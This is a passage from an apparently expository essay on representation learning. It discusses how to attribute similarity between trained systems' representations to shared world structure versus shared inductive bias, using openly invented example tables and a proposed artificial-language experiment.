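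Inductive biases probably come to fit the world through selection. Evolution kept the nervous systems that helped animals survive, and engineers kept the architectures that worked. If so, part of what an experiment attributes to the learner was originally caused by the world. An animal born with edge detectors, for example, probably has them because its ancestors lived in a world with edges.

The distinction is still useful. Engineers also choose architectures to suit the available hardware, and several quite different biases may work equally well. In an experiment, the learner's design is fixed before training begins, and researchers can vary it separately from the data, however that design came about.

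### When one can divide the credit

Imagine that researchers compare two trained systems on a common set of test inputs, using a similarity score that they have corrected for chance. The systems may have the same design or different ones, and may have learned from the same world or different ones. Here is one set of invented results:

| | Same world | Different worlds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same learner | 0.8 | 0.3 |
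| Different learners | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Sharing a world adds 0.5 to the similarity in both rows, and sharing a design adds 0.2 in both columns. The two contributions are independent, so we can attribute 0.5 of the total increase of 0.7, or 71%, to the world and the rest to the design.

Other results would make this calculation meaningless:

| Pattern | Share both | Share only the world | Share only the design | Share neither |
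|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate contributions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both needed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If both are needed, the world adds 0.7 for systems with the same design and nothing for the others. Splitting the credit equally would be a convention, as it would be to split the credit for a rectangle's area between its length and width. The proof about SGD and deep linear networks is an example, because the data determine the representation only for networks that learn in a particular way. The text experiments of Fu and colleagues come close, since their models separated numbers by last digit only when they had both informative text and a suitable architecture.

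If world structure and inductive bias are each enough to produce a representation, removing just one has no effect, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither matters. For example, a network may become insensitive to an object's position either through convolution or through training on images that show objects in different positions.

Even the shares in a well-behaved table depend on the scale. Suppose the four scores were 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Sharing a world then doubles the score in both rows, so the contributions are independent on a logarithmic scale. On the raw scale, it adds 0.4 in one row and 0.2 in the other, which looks like an interaction. Nothing about CKA or mKNN makes either scale the right one.

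An artificial language would be a practical way to fill the table. Researchers could invent 1,000 words and tie each to a time of year, so that words from the same season tend to occur together. A second world would use the same words but assign them to different times at random. The learners could be a transformer and a purely count-based method, such as positive PMI with SVD. Four comparisons would be needed:

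- For the same learner and the same world, compare two transformers with different random starts that learned from separate samples of text about one calendar.
- For the same learner and different worlds, give each transformer a different calendar.
- For different learners and the same world, compare a transformer with the count-based method, again on separate samples about one calendar.
- For different learners and different worlds, give the transformer one calendar and the count-based method the other. Any similarity left here must come from the test words, the measure or a bias that both methods share.

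The answer would apply only to the learners and worlds in the experiment. If researchers compared only transformers of slightly different sizes, the learner's share would be close to zero because the learners hardly differed. If they compared only collections of web photographs, the world's share would be small for the same reason.

Comparing different learners has a further limit, since every learner has biases. A transformer and a count-based method differ in architecture and fitting method, but both compress the vocabulary into far fewer dimensions than there are words. If they agreed closely about one calendar but not about two, gradient descent could not be a necessary cause of the agreement, but compression still could be. To test the role of compression, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with vectors long enough to store the whole co-occurrence table.
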